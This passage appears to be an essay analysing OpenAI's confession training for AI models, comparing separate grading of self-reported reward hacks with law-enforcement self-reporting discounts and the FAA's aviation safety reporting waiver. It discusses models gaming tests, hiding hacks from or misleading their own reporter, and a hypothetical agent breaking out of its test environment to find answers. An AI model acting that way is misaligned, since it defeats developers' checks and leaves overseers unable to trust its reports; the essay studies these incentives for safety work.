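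In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers avoid reinforcing reward hacks, clean up their training datasets and tune graders to penalise exploits, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These guidelines make repairing the tests more attractive. An admission is often the easiest evidence to get that an attempt was a hack, but OpenAI has promised not to use it to mark down that attempt. Developers can instead use it to improve the tests, which can then catch the exploit from the answer alone.

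The guidelines also recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. This is hard to guarantee, as OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning showed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake. A similar error could expose a confession to the judge that grades the answer. The developers would then be training on a combined reward while believing they had kept their promise.

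### Letting an honest model set rewards

OpenAI promises that nothing a model confesses will count against it in training. Wang and colleagues suggest an idea that seems to conflict with this promise, though they describe the idea as speculative. If researchers could reliably turn a model into an honest version of itself, they write, developers might take the honest version's assessments into account when rewarding the original.

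The conflict is clearest when one model writes both the answer and the report on it. Suppose developers lower the task reward when the model confesses to a hack, but still apply that reward only to the answer's tokens. The honesty reward still favours a truthful report, but the answer now earns more when the report omits the hack. The model would gain by choosing hacks it tends not to report, or by adding a comment to the answer that misleads it when it writes the report. Separate grading does not reward such influence on the report. Because the answer and the report share weights, penalising confessed hacks could also make the reports less honest.

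A separate reporter with frozen parameters would avoid some of this, because the penalty cannot train it to stay silent. But the agent can still learn hacks that the reporter misses. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that lie detectors are safe to train against only if they are robust enough. The best detector in their study was a model trained for honesty and then asked to classify statements. It reached an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.82 for asking the original model about its own statements. That is useful for an audit, but the detector probably still misses many lies that a model could learn to tell during training.

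A frozen reporter also goes out of date as the agent changes. A new reporter made from the current agent would be up to date, but could copy any concealment the agent has learned. Using a frozen reporter looks safest when it is very hard to fool and comes from a model that never lost reward for its admissions. Even then, using its assessments to repair tests would put less pressure on the reporter than using them to score individual answers.

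### Reduced penalties for self-reporting

Law enforcement faces the same dilemma, and economists have worked out a compromise. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model an authority that examines people at random and fines those who have committed a harmful act. If it examines a person with probability p and the fine is s, anyone who commits the act expects to pay ps on average. The authority then offers a smaller fine, r, to people who report themselves, and does not examine them. People who have committed the act will report it if

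r ≤ ps

If r equals ps, the certain fine for reporting matches the average fine for staying silent. The model assumes that people tell the truth when the two are equal, and in practice a slightly smaller r would give them a reason to. The harmful act is no more attractive than before, so the fines still deter it. The authority also saves money because it no longer has to examine those who report.

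For the coding agent, Kaplow and Shavell's rule falls between the combined reward and separate grading. In the earlier example with the heavier penalty, an undetected hack scored 1 and a detected hack scored −5, so s is 6. The combined reward deducts all 6 points for an admitted hack, while their rule would deduct only 6 × p.

| Chance of detecting a hack | Points lost by admitting it | Score for an admitted hack | Does honest work, at 0.1, score higher? |
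|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.994 | No |

An admitted hack and a silent one now score the same on average, so training doesn't favour silence. The reduced penalty deters hacking only if the developers' own checks catch more than 15% of hacks. When the checks catch very few hacks, the penalty for an admitted hack has to be close to zero. If they catch none (p = 0), the rule sets no penalty, which is what OpenAI promises.

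Admissions could considerably reduce the number of checks developers need. Suppose half of 1,000 attempts are hacks, and developers check 30% of attempts. If the agent admits every hack, they need to check only 30% of the other 500, which is 150 checks instead of 300. They can use the time saved to make those checks more thorough.

The rule is hard to apply in training because the developers would need to know p, the chance of detection, for each kind of hack. If they overestimate it, the penalty for admission is too high and the agent learns not to admit the hack. The chance of detection can also fall during training as the agent finds hacks that the checks miss, so a penalty that was right at the start may soon be too large.

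Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people stay silent in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small, or offenders may underestimate the risk of being caught. Some don't know they have broken a rule, like the confused models that failed to confess in OpenAI's tests. Others know they are unlikely to be caught in their case, as a model might if it could predict what its judge would miss.

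The model also implies that if examinations sometimes go wrong and all the guilty have reported themselves, the authority punishes only innocent people for false denials. An honesty reward with a heavy penalty for omissions would have the same problem once the agent became honest, because the penalty would then fall only on true reports that the judge had misread.

### Limited immunity for pilots

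The US system for reporting aviation safety problems is a different compromise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, started it in 1975 for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. The FAA expected to get more information if it did not handle the reports itself, so NASA collects them and removes identifying details.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections. The first is that the agency does not use a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This protection resembles OpenAI's promise about confessions. The second applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The agency can still find that the person broke the rules, but it waives the fine or suspension if they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when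 they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and revealed no lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years. NASA also warns people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, because it forwards these to the authorities with names attached.

OpenAI's promise is less generous than the waiver in one way, because a model that admits a hack still loses the reward if hidden tests catch it. But the promise is much more generous towards deliberate misconduct. A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no waiver, whereas a model that deliberately hacks a test and admits it keeps whatever reward the hack earned. Developers can therefore use separate grading to learn about hacks but not to deter them, and any deterrence has to come from checks that don't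 depend on the confession.

The exclusion of crimes and accidents also suggests a difficult case for separate grading. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment to find the answers, then admits it. If the developers keep their promise, training reinforces the break-out. Dropping every attempt at that problem from training would avoid this without treating the admitted break-out worse than a silent one on the same problem. This would still technically break the promise, since the agent would have kept its reward if no attempt had led to an admission, but that seems acceptable for conduct this dangerous.

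NASA's role is easier to copy. The team that repairs the tests needs to know that an agent can pass by storing ten routes, but not which attempt did it. If another team received the confessions and passed on only a description of each flaw, the people who set task rewards could not penalize the attempt that revealed it.

### Is confession training in use?

It is unclear whether OpenAI uses confession training in any model it has released. In December 2025, the company said it planned to scale up its proof of concept. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues wrote that they had an opportunity to integrate the method across all of OpenAI's production environments for reinforcement learning, and that they hoped to test whether the results would hold at a larger scale.

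Later accounts of OpenAI's safeguards do not settle this question. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express's list of measures from this post includes live monitoring and tamper-proof records of agents' actions, but not confessions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described monitoring that relies on a model's reasoning and actions and covers all internal deployments with tool access.

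There is no known public confirmation that a released model has learned to confess under separate grading, though one may have. The published results therefore describe experimental models, and the models people use today may not report their own faults equally well.
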